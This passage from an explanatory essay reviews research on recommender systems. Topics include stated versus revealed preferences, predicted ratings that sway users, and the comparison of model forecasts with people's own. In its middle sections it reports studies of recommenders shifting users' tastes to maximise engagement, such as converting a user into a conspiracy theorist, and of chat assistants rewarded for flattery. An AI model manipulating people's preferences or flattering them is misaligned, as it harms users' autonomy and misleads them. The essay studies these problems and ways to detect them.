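Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. Its ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of another race lower in American users' feeds, and posts by Muslim friends lower in Hindu users' feeds in India. This held after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts. When asked, users said they valued posts from these friends as much as posts from friends in their own group.

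Kleinberg and Mullainathan blame automatic behaviour, since people scroll through posts with little thought. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the same pattern. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, but bias also seemed to increase in a laboratory experiment when people had to choose quickly, which supports the explanation.

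People may click on a post automatically, but they usually have to think a little to read it to the end or write a comment. If they click on a certain kind of post far more often than they finish reading it, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want. A platform could give more weight to the more deliberate actions in its log, though even those aren't fully deliberate. To estimate what people would do with full deliberation, it would have to extrapolate beyond its data, which requires a theory of how the bias in people's choices changes as they think harder.

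Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that formal theories of this kind mostly don't exist yet, but a partial correction can be useful. Search engine developers learned long ago that people click on the top results partly because of their position, and rankings improved once developers allowed for this.

Some preferences have no matching action. Lazar and colleagues give the example of wanting online debate to support democracy. A user can click on a post or ignore it, but neither shows whether she wants this, so even a perfect theory of clicking would not reveal her preference.

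### Tests with real users

Two studies from 2026 compared what people say they want from a feed with what they do. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, surveyed American social media users aged 18 to 24. People often said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable. Of the 38 people who passed the initial checks, only four showed no gap between what they said and what they did.

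The researchers excluded those four and interviewed 20 of the others, who then put together a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants considered their feeds better and more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. The researchers had them judge what would be good for someone else so that they would be less inclined to give answers that made them look good, but this means the study can't show whether they would have enjoyed such a feed themselves.

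*Compass* (2026) tested a system that asks people, while they scroll, what they want to see more or less of. For its users, 49% of the content matched what they had said they wanted more of, compared with 20% for people with controls outside the feed. This content also made up 59% of their watch time, compared with 21%. People did watch such content when it was available, so their stated preferences were more than aspirations.

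They rated their time as better spent than the comparison group did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, or people may not have enjoyed what they asked for any more than what they would have seen anyway. Neither study measured both how much people expected to enjoy particular posts and how much they then enjoyed them, so neither directly tests the mistake in the drama example.

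### The case for behavioural data

In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one of the fictional executives gives the simplest defence of learning from behaviour. He says that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm got it right, and if they don't like them, they will stop. He also asks who gets to decide which of a person's conflicting desires is the real one, which is a fair challenge to any model that prioritises what people want on reflection.

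Under the two-selves model, he seems partly right about people stopping. The user in the table does leave, but only after her visits have lost all their value, and until then everything looks like success.

His position is stronger on the alternatives. Lyngs and colleagues point out that what people say they want depends on whether the question mentions gains or losses, and on when it is asked. People may also claim to want more serious news than they do. Clicks have other biases, but not these, because they aren't answers to a question.

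Unthinking choices can still be good ones, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan note, because practice in a predictable setting can make intuition reliable. Someone who puts on the same radio station every morning without thinking may have worked out years ago that it suits her.

Behavioural data are also plentiful and inexpensive to collect. Kleinberg and colleagues say that surveys typically produce orders of magnitude less data than platforms collect by watching what people do, and they want platforms to keep using these behavioural data without being misled by them. Whether the quantity makes up for the bias depends on how large the bias is.

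Suppose the difference the woman expected between the two programmes had been off by only 0.2 points. The app's estimate from 10,000 choices would then also be off by about 0.2 points. She would have to rate each programme about 200 times for the typical error from ratings to be that small, so her choices would be a much better source. But the difference she expected was actually off by 4 points. A single rating of each programme would typically miss the difference by 2.8 points, which makes it a better guide to what she enjoys than all 10,000 choices.

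## When the system changes the preferences it measures

Ratings can fully correct an app's mistake only if the app hasn't influenced them. Suppose the app displays a predicted rating beside each programme, and the woman sees an 8 for the crime drama as she enters her own rating. She would have given it a 5, but after seeing the 8 she gives it a 6. The prediction now appears to be off by two points, when it was really off by three.

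The app could also make its prediction come true by changing what she enjoys. If it plays her the drama every night because it predicts she will rate it 8, she may grow fond of the characters and, after a month, honestly rate it 8. The physician who spread typhoid with his fingers confirmed his own predictions in a similar way.

### One log, several explanations

Suppose a man listens to more and more jazz on a streaming service over a year, and his ratings of jazz albums rise from about 5 to about 7. His taste may have changed for reasons unrelated to the service, perhaps because his sister took up the saxophone.

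Or he may have discovered a taste he had all along. In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people have stable underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Their early choices can look impulsive, and their later ones become more consistent. On this view, the man would have rated jazz a 7 at any time, as long as he had heard enough of it first.

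The service may also have changed him. It could have played him jazz until he came to like it, or it could have changed only what he reports, by displaying high predictions beside the jazz albums. His log would look the same in all these cases:

| What happened | The old rating of 5 | The new rating of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| His taste changed on its own | Right at the time | Right now |
| He discovered his taste | An early mistake | A better estimate of a taste he always had |
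| The service changed his taste | Right at the time | Right now, but partly the service's doing |
| The service changed only his report | Still right | Too high |

The service can predict his next rating by giving more weight to recent ones, but it has to determine which row he is in to learn what he enjoys.

Discovering a taste and acquiring one may not be entirely separate. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that preferences shape behaviour, but that behaviour often comes first and creates a new preference. A year of listening to jazz might give the man a taste for it that he would never have developed if the service had started him on folk.

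### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Researchers have good evidence that displayed predictions change the preferences people report. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) describes three experiments on the film site MovieLens. In one, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, members re-rated films while the site displayed a "prediction" that sometimes differed from their earlier rating. Their ratings were fairly consistent but tended to move towards the prediction, sometimes far enough to change from negative to positive. Members rating films for the first time also moved towards the prediction, whether or not the researchers had skewed it.

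A University of Michigan lecture on the study puts members' consistency at about 60%, and higher when they saw an accurate prediction. The increase may have occurred only because seeing the prediction reminded people what to enter. Measuring the noise in ratings with predictions on the screen would therefore probably underestimate it.

Those who re-rated films also had to remember how much they had liked them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, instead tested people immediately after they watched something. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Most saw a "predicted" rating that the researchers had made up, either 1.5 or 4.5:

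| When they saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system still in early testing | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. The difference in the top row is 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. People therefore seem to have treated the prediction as information and discounted it when it came from an unreliable source.

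The middle row helps separate a change in taste from a change in what people report. A prediction that people saw only after the episode can't have affected how much they enjoyed it, yet it moved their ratings about as much as one they saw beforehand. The simplest explanation is that the prediction influenced them while they were deciding what rating to enter.

In the second experiment, the researchers took a real recommender's predictions and raised them by 1.5 stars for some of the 197 participants and lowered them by 1.5 for others. Measured against the original predictions, the two groups' ratings ended up about half a star apart, or 0.53 standard deviations. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes beside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 stars. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star of shift.

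If the same share applies to the woman's ten-point scale, she would rate the drama 5 + 0.35 × 3, or about 6.1, and the documentary about 6.7. She would still rate the documentary higher, but by only 0.6 points instead of 2.

The app would also look more accurate than it is. Its prediction for the drama was 3 points too high, but it would record an error of only about 2 points. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) describes such ratings as contaminating what users later feed into the system.

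The contamination slows learning but need not stop it. Suppose the jazz listener would rate jazz albums 3 stars on his own, and the service starts by predicting 4. After each rating, it moves its prediction a fifth of the way toward the rating he gave. If the service hides its predictions, its error falls from 1 star to about 0.11 after ten albums. If it displays them, and each one pulls his rating 35% of the way toward it, the error after ten albums is still about 0.25.

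### When the taste moves too

Now suppose the man reports honestly, but his taste moves a twentieth of the way towards the prediction after each album, because a high prediction makes the service play more jazz. The prediction falls from 4 and his taste rises from 3 until they meet at 3.2, after which the service's predictions are right on average. Four-fifths of the improvement came from learning about him and the rest from changing him, but the service's accuracy figures would not show this split.

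A system could also gain by moving people's tastes somewhere more convenient. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content exists for them. If designers train a recommender to maximise engagement over months, training may favour whatever shifts people towards those tastes, even though nobody intended it. Carroll and colleagues propose a way to check for this before releasing a new recommender:

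1. Take old logs of what users saw and chose, and train a model to estimate each user's current tastes from that history. The method assumes a rule for how tastes produce choices, much like the exponential rule in the drama example, so it can test the estimates against the choices people made.
2. Simulate the new recommender. It produces a list, the model predicts what the user would pick and how her tastes would change, and the simulation adds the pick to her history and repeats the process.
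3. Simulate the same users with a safe baseline. One baseline assumes that their tastes stay as they were at the start. The other uses the tastes they would develop if a recommender showed them random items, which the researchers call "natural" shifts.
4. Measure the difference by how much less users would value the same items under the baseline tastes. If the man values an album at 7 but would have valued it at 5 after a year of random albums, that counts as 2 points of shift.
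5. Retrain the recommender with a penalty for these differences, so that it scores well only if its choices would also have pleased users with the baseline tastes.

The researchers tested this on simulated users only. Here are the total scores when the recommenders could train on those users directly:

| Recommender | Value to users' current tastes | Value to their original tastes | Value to the tastes they would have after random items |
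|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next response | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The long-term recommender satisfied users after changing their preferences, but its choices would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, though a company might disagree.

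Carroll and colleagues built an incentive to manipulate users into their simulation. The simulated users drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy, and they behave more predictably with certain tastes, so a recommender does better when users have those tastes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce manipulation where it exists, but not that real recommenders manipulate people. The learned model also overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-term recommender, at 8.9 instead of the true 6.3, though it still ranked that recommender below the penalised one.

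With real people, the method's results would also reflect any mistaken forecasts behind their choices. If the app helped the woman with the crime drama discover that she prefers documentaries, the change would count as a harmful shift under the baseline that holds her tastes fixed.

### Which version of a person to serve

Even perfect measurements of how someone's preferences change would not determine which preferences a system should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

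Another example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Judged by his preferences at the time, the first video scores −100 and each later one scores +100. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Going by Bob's original preferences can also go wrong, though it seems safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he turns out to hate, and keep him there.

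Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules:

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if he ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The system blocks later changes of mind, or makes Derek miserable |
| The one he would have had without the system | It can't help him improve on that |
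| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| His reaction to the next item alone | Clickbait does well |
| One version that designers treat as authoritative | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version's, with none worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement come closest to judging by each moment. Training chat assistants on ratings people give afterwards is closer to judging by the end and can reward flattery.

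We can't tell from the scores alone which rule is right. If we replaced the conspiracy videos with opera, which Bob dreads at first and later adores, many people would approve of the influence, even though every score would be the same. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows what each version of Bob wants and how he changes from one to another. A longer history could at best supply that knowledge, so it would not resolve the disagreement between the versions of Bob.

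Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't has a guilty pleasure. Conversely, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually got him to enjoy mushrooms would change his taste in a way he would welcome. The 2022 method would penalise this change if a random recommender wouldn't have produced it, which is why Ashton and Franklin find its definition of "natural" unsatisfactory.

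People also care how their preferences change, and Franklin and colleagues call these concerns "preference-change preferences". The jazz listener might be glad to learn about jazz from a well-made course, but object if the service had quietly hidden everything else. Ashton and Franklin propose that a system ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, similar to the way film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

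Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that a system might get around this by changing people's meta-preferences. Consent also requires people to judge a future in which they like different things, which Kahneman and Snell's yogurt eaters could barely do even a week ahead. The mushroom hater can say he would welcome coming to like mushrooms without predicting whether he will, but he needs some idea of what else might change. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone who vaguely wishes he liked exercise may still have good reason to stay at home.

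### Experiments on real attitudes

Most large experiments with real people have measured political attitudes and found much smaller changes than the simulation did. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some participants got three recommendations from the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side.

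The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their political attitudes. In the fourth experiment, people who watched increasingly extreme videos also showed little change in attitude. A system that inferred opinions from viewing alone, without accounting for its recommendations, could have wrongly inferred that people's opinions had shifted.

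Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over months, or effects on a few susceptible people. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also caution in an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that academic experiments face practical limits on the effects they can detect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer test on a real platform. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The share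 who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither change altered which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

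Turning the algorithm on probably had a different effect from turning it off because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Their chronological feeds then consisted of accounts they had chosen partly under the algorithm's influence. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, but the results from X suggest that such a test can miss influence that has already occurred.

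The kind of content may matter more than which side it favours. Gauthier and colleagues mention another experiment on X, in which moving posts hostile to political opponents up or down the feed changed how people felt about the other party. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain says that changing people's exposure to different ideologies often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warns against generalising from the heated last weeks of the 2024 election campaign.

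We can't learn much about music from these results, because someone who has held a view on gun control for twenty years may be harder to move than someone who has heard three jazz albums. Real services also learn from their users, whereas the recommendations in the experiment by Liu and colleagues didn't adapt to participants. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports less reassuring results from experiments in which rankings changed in response to the activity of hundreds of participants.

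### How to tell the explanations apart

A streaming service could find out why its listeners' jazz ratings rise by randomly assigning new users to different versions. It should use new users because, as on X, existing ones may carry the effects of earlier recommendations with them. Suppose one group waits a year before joining, another hears random albums, and two groups get personalised recommendations, with predicted ratings visible to only one of them. Everyone rates the same sample of jazz albums at the start and the end. The results might look like this:

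| Group | Average jazz rating at the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Random albums | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Personalised, predictions hidden | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, predictions visible when rating | 5.0 | 7.0 |

In this invented example, ratings rose by 0.3 points without the service. Hearing random albums added 0.6, which personalisation can't explain. Showing people the predictions added another 0.4, probably by changing what they reported. The service could check this by hiding the predictions and asking people for their ratings again.

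The 0.7-point difference between the random albums and the hidden predictions is harder to interpret, because personalised listeners may have heard more jazz and so had more chance to discover that they liked it. To control for this, the service could give another group the same amount of jazz but choose the albums at random.

A simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.12 standard deviations on X. Recruiting that many people is expensive for a university but easy for a service with millions of users.

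This design would still not separate discovering a taste from acquiring one, since both require listening. Varying the order in which people hear the music might separate them. The service could play some listeners two months of jazz and then two months of folk, reverse the order for others, and ask everyone to rate both after a break. If people have stable tastes and four months is long enough to discover them, the two groups should give the same ratings on average. If each group prefers whatever it heard first, the service has helped to create the preference it is measuring.

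## Tests of models against people's own predictions

Even if a streaming service could show that it hadn't changed its listeners' tastes, it would still need to test whether it predicts those tastes better than the listeners do. It would have to ask them how much they expect to like something, make its own prediction, and compare both with their later ratings. Most researchers have instead compared a model with another person, such as a friend or spouse. The model is usually more accurate, but a friend lacks much of what the user could report about herself, so a model that predicts better than the friend might still predict worse than the user.

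### Predicting someone else

In *Who predicts better?*, Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues (2008) had active MovieLens members predict another member's film ratings from that member's profile. According to Chen and colleagues, collaborative filtering was more accurate on average, although some people were more accurate than the system. *Recommendation as Generalization* adds that even strangers could do better than the system for people with unusual profiles. That makes sense, because collaborative filtering relies on people with similar histories, and few people have histories similar to those of someone with unusual tastes.

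Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran a similar contest with jokes in *Making sense of recommendations*, and their recommender predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. According to *It's No Joke*, which quotes a Forbes article on the study, there were 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, and 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years. The recommender picked the jokes people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for humans. If each test was a choice between two jokes, guessing would have scored 50%, so neither did very well. Jokes also can't be used to test a recommender against a person's own predictions, because she has to read a joke to judge it, and by then she knows whether it is funny.

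*Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, an early study of three book recommenders and three film recommenders, found that users' friends consistently made better recommendations than the systems. However, the friends mostly reminded users of interests they already had, while the systems often suggested things that were new to them. Reminders are more likely to suit a user's taste than new suggestions, so this comparison may have favoured the friends.

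The largest study, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), used Facebook Likes to predict how 86,220 volunteers had answered a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model's judgments correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends, according to the abstract reprinted by Bownds (2015). Stanford News (2015) reports that the model was about as accurate as a spouse.

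The volunteers' own answers were the standard in this comparison, so the model could not have been more accurate than they were. Another comparison used personality scores to predict outcomes including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. For some of the outcomes, the model's scores were better predictors than the volunteers' own. But a personality score is an indirect way to predict whether someone smokes, and the researchers did not ask the volunteers to predict the outcomes themselves.

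### When a stranger's report helps

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people predict their feelings better when they know how someone else felt. In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date before going on it. Some were first given a photograph of the man and a short profile, with details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others were given only the rating out of 100 that another woman had given her own date with him.

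Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) reports that women predicting how much they would enjoy a date made errors 49% smaller when they had only another woman's rating than when they had the man's profile. However, 84% of the women believed that a profile would help them more with a future date. In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel if a peer judged them to have an unflattering personality type. Reading how one other student had reacted reduced their errors by 63%, compared with reading descriptions of the types. Both experiments were small. The study's abstract lists 25 and 88 participants, although Time reports 33 women in the first.

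The four-part rating equation from the concert example helps explain why this works. A stranger's rating of a date contains information about *q*, the man's general appeal. It also contains things that don't carry over to the next woman: how generously the stranger rates, how well she and the man suited each other, and how the evening happened to go. If *Q* is the variance in general appeal and *S* is the variance of everything else, then the correlation between two women's ratings is

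*correlation* = *Q* / (*Q* + *S*)

If general appeal has a standard deviation of 20 points and everything else has one of 10, the correlation is 400/500, or 0.8. If the figures are reversed, it is 0.2. Averaging the ratings of many women would raise these correlations to at most about 0.89 and 0.45, because the average contains no information about a woman's own match with the man.

Gilbert calls this use of another person's experience "surrogation", and Chen and colleagues describe collaborative filtering as surrogation at scale. A recommender uses reports from thousands of strangers instead of one, and gives more weight to strangers whose histories resemble the user's. This lets it partly estimate how well an item suits that user, as well as how much people like it in general.

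Surrogation, or predicting one person's reaction from other people's, works best where people agree. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert predicts that if two random people ranked all possible human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%. He accepts that surrogation works badly where reactions vary widely. Nearly everyone prefers dinner to a broken leg, but people don't need a recommender for choices that obvious. Other people's reactions are much less useful for ranking two films that both look promising.

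The speed-dating experiment also didn't compare a model with a person, because the women made every forecast themselves and only their information differed. Someone choosing a film usually has both kinds of information, since she has read the description and probably heard what other people thought. The experiment shows that other people's reactions are useful, but not whether a system that has them would predict better than a person who has some of them too.

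### Predicting one's own film ratings

Chen and colleagues made that comparison, using the expectations that Aridor and colleagues had collected on MovieLens. The site showed its prompt 3.0 million times, and 3,200 members responded with 26,020 forecasts of how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. Members rated the film at least a day after forecasting in only 551 cases, which came from 277 members, so there was about one usable case for every 5,450 prompts.

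The one-day minimum was meant to remove corrections. Another 284 ratings came within a day of the forecast, 202 of them within half an hour, which is too soon for anyone to have finished a feature film. These members had probably just realised that they had already seen the film.

The researchers compared the forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions and with three models they trained themselves. One was matrix factorization, which represented each member and each film with 64 numbers. An "item neighbourhood" model started from the member's and the film's averages, then adjusted for how the member had rated the 20 most similar films. A "stacked" model combined all these predictions with facts such as the film's age and genre, and learned from other members in the study how to weight them. The models could draw on up to 33.0 million ratings, including everything the member had rated before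 making the forecast.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of a member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stacked model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| Member's and film's averages | 0.41 | 0.79 | 58% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
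| Film's average alone | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

The members had the highest correlation and the smallest errors. Their correlation was 0.10 higher than the stacked model's (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). Their forecasts also showed almost no overall bias, differing from their later ratings by an average of only 0.02 stars. Films they expected to give three stars received 3.1 on average. They were only slightly too hopeful about the films they most looked forward to, giving an average of 4.5 stars to those they expected to give five.

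MovieLens did worse than a combination of the member's average rating and the film's, partly because of how the researchers who built the dataset chose the films. In 445 of the 551 cases, the film came from the hundred that MovieLens had ranked highest for that member. Its predictions for these films were all high and close together, so they could do little to distinguish the ones the member would like more. They were also too high, by half a star across the whole sample. Some of this is expected, because a system's highest predictions will include many that are high by mistake. In the 60 cases where the film came from a broader selection, the correlation rose to 0.54 for MovieLens's predictions, though it rose to 0.84 for the members' own predictions.

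So 0.34 understates how well MovieLens predicts ratings in general. But a recommender has to choose among its own top candidates, and MovieLens ranked a member's films within that group only slightly better than chance. The trained models are a fairer test of what can be predicted from a log of ratings.

### What the member adds

Chen and colleagues use the rating equation to explain the members' advantage. A model with millions of ratings can estimate a popular film's general appeal precisely, and it can estimate how generously a member rates once she has rated enough films. But it can estimate the match between the film and the member only as far as her past ratings reveal it. The member has rougher information about the film's general appeal, from reviews and word of mouth, but she also has her own reaction to the trailer, the cast and the premise.

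Suppose a film averages 3.6 stars and a woman usually rates films 0.4 lower than other people do. Her predicted rating is then 3.2. She has liked similar films a little more than expected, so collaborative filtering raises the prediction to 3.4. But she has seen the trailer and can't stand the lead actor, so she expects to give it a 2. When she watches the film, the actor is less annoying than she feared, and she gives it 2.5. The model's prediction was 0.9 stars too high and hers was 0.5 too low. The average of the two predictions, 2.7, would have been only 0.2 too high.

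The MovieLens results fit this account. Chen and colleagues subtracted from each rating what the member's and film's averages predicted. The members' forecasts still correlated at 0.63 with the remainder, compared with 0.47 for the best model's predictions. The members' forecasts therefore reflected more than how good a film was or how strictly they rated films.

Adding a member's forecast to the stacked model's other inputs reduced its squared error by 26%. The gain is more modest in stars, with the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falling from 0.96 to 0.83. The gain held up when the researchers fitted the models to forecasts made before 17 August 2023 and tested them on later ones.

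Adding the models' information to the member's forecast helped less than the reverse, and the improvement could have been due to chance. The models may still have added useful information, since a regression that included both gave matrix factorization and the member's forecast almost equal weight. The sample may be too small to show how much the model's information would help with new cases.

Members were worse at judging when their own forecasts were reliable. Those who said they were completely sure were off by 0.48 stars on average, compared with 0.99 for matrix factorization on the same films. But people were surest about films they expected to love or hate, and the models rarely predicted extreme ratings. Once the researchers accounted for this, greater certainty did not predict a larger accuracy advantage over the model. Among members who made the same forecast, the surest were somewhat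 too optimistic compared with the least sure.

### Choosing between films

Ranking a member's films is closer to what a recommender does than predicting exact ratings. Chen and colleagues could test ranking only on the 77 members who had given at least two films different ratings. The members ordered 72% of the film pairs correctly, and the trained models ordered 64% to 67% correctly. Those gaps could easily be due to chance, so the models may have been as good as the members or several percentage points worse.

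The study therefore provides stronger evidence for the members' absolute accuracy than for their relative accuracy. Among these 77 people, most of the members' estimated advantage over the stacked model came from predicting their average rating, and very little came from predicting which films they would rate higher than others. Even the overall advantage was too small to distinguish from zero in this group.

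A good recommender may therefore choose between films as well as a user can, but the user is probably better at predicting whether any of them is worth staying up for.

### Does a longer history close the gap?

More history improved the models. When the researchers updated matrix factorization only once a month, so that it lacked members' latest ratings, the correlation between its predictions and later ratings was 0.42 instead of 0.54. The difference was large because 172 of the 551 cases came from members whose first recorded rating came after the monthly update. These members had typically entered about a hundred ratings by the time they made their forecasts, and the outdated model had none of those ratings.

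It is less clear whether a longer history lets the models predict as well as the person does. With all the ratings included, members scored 0.76 and matrix factorization 0.57 among those newcomers, compared with 0.64 and 0.54 among established members. The item neighbourhood model reached 0.60 for the established members. The members' advantage over matrix factorization was smaller in the established group, as we would expect if history helps the model catch up, but this difference between the groups could be chance.

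The number of ratings a film had received made a clearer difference. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, the members' correlation was 0.65 and matrix factorization's was 0.41. The members' advantage also seemed larger in genres they seldom rated, though this result was borderline. A long log helps mostly with the kinds of film already in it, so a thousand ratings of thrillers may be little help in predicting what a member will think of musicals.

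The models did best on films that members had forgotten seeing. In 238 cases, a member forecast a rating for a film they said they had not seen, but had rated it at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. The members' forecasts correlated with these old ratings at 0.67. The models' predictions, made without the old ratings, correlated with them slightly more strongly, at 0.70 for matrix factorization and 0.73 for the item neighbourhood.

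These members had a median of 1,941 past ratings, compared with 471 in the main sample. The films also had about twice as many ratings and were several years older. Because these differences occur together, we can't tell how much the longer histories contributed. The result does show that a model can match people's forecasts when it has a lot of data on both the member and the film.

Summaries of a member's earlier forecasts did not detectably improve the model's predictions, even for members who had made ten or more. Chen and colleagues summarised the forecasts in several ways, including by giving more weight to films similar to the new one. The member's forecast for the film in question still improved the predictions a good deal. A better summary might let a system learn, for example, that a member regularly expects to like action films more than the model predicts, and stop asking. But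 these results suggest that much of what the member knows is about the particular film.

### How consistent the ratings are

Noise in the ratings limits how accurate both the members' and the models' forecasts can be. On MovieLens, 615 members re-rated films they had first rated typically three years earlier, giving 1,444 pairs. The two ratings matched exactly 49% of the time and had a correlation of 0.86. If the errors in the two ratings were independent, a perfect predictor of a member's settled opinion would reach a correlation of √0.86, or about 0.93. The members' forecasts, at 0.69, are well short of that.

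The true limit for forecasts is probably lower. Unless a member watches the film again, both her ratings refer to the same viewing, with the same company and mood. Comparing them measures how consistently she rates one memory, but a forecaster also doesn't know what the company and mood will be. Members may also remember their earlier ratings, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The films differ from those in the main comparison too, so 0.93 is only a rough guide.

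### Reasons to doubt the result

The 551 ratings are 2.1% of the forecasts, and they come from film enthusiasts who chose to answer an optional question. Aridor and colleagues warn about selective responses and limited coverage of the catalogue. People who enjoy predicting their own ratings may be better at it than most, and the study doesn't measure how accurately someone who watches three films a year would forecast.

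Members also chose what to watch, and they later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely led to a rating, such as low forecasts. In the version restricted to films with a reasonable chance of being rated, the members' correlation rose to 0.75, compared with 0.53 for matrix factorization. The correction can't account for reasons for watching that aren't in the data. For example, a woman who expects to hate a film but watches it because her sister recommends it may not represent people who expected to hate it and didn't watch it.

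Making a forecast might also influence the later rating, either because members want to be consistent or because their memory of the film has drifted towards what they expected. If they were simply repeating their forecasts, the correlation between forecasts and ratings should weaken as they forget the number they gave. It was still 0.69 when at least a month had passed. After three months it fell to 0.59, but the correlation for matrix factorization also fell, to 0.50. After six months, it was 0.59 for members and 0.37 for matrix factorization.

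The forgotten films are the best check, because a forecast can't affect a rating that someone entered years before. The members' correlation of 0.67 for those films is close to the 0.69 in the main sample. However, some members may have faintly remembered the film, which would have helped them forecast their old rating even though they thought they were guessing.

The evidence that members are good at ordering films is weaker. When at least three months separated the forecast from the rating, members ordered only 56% of their films correctly, compared with 66% for matrix factorization and 73% for the item neighbourhood. Only 27 members had enough ratings for this test, so the figures are uncertain. Still, members' apparent skill at ordering films may depend partly on remembering their forecasts, or their tastes may drift in ways that make old forecasts less useful.

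There is little sign that members copied the predictions that MovieLens displays around the site. Their forecasts matched the site's prediction, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% when the researchers randomly paired each member's forecasts with predictions for other films. Members also kept their lead for films that had not appeared in their recorded recommendation lists.

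Members predict the rating itself better than the models do under every check, except where the models have the most data. These checks do not replace an experiment in which people forecast their ratings and are then assigned films to watch.

### Moods and behaviour

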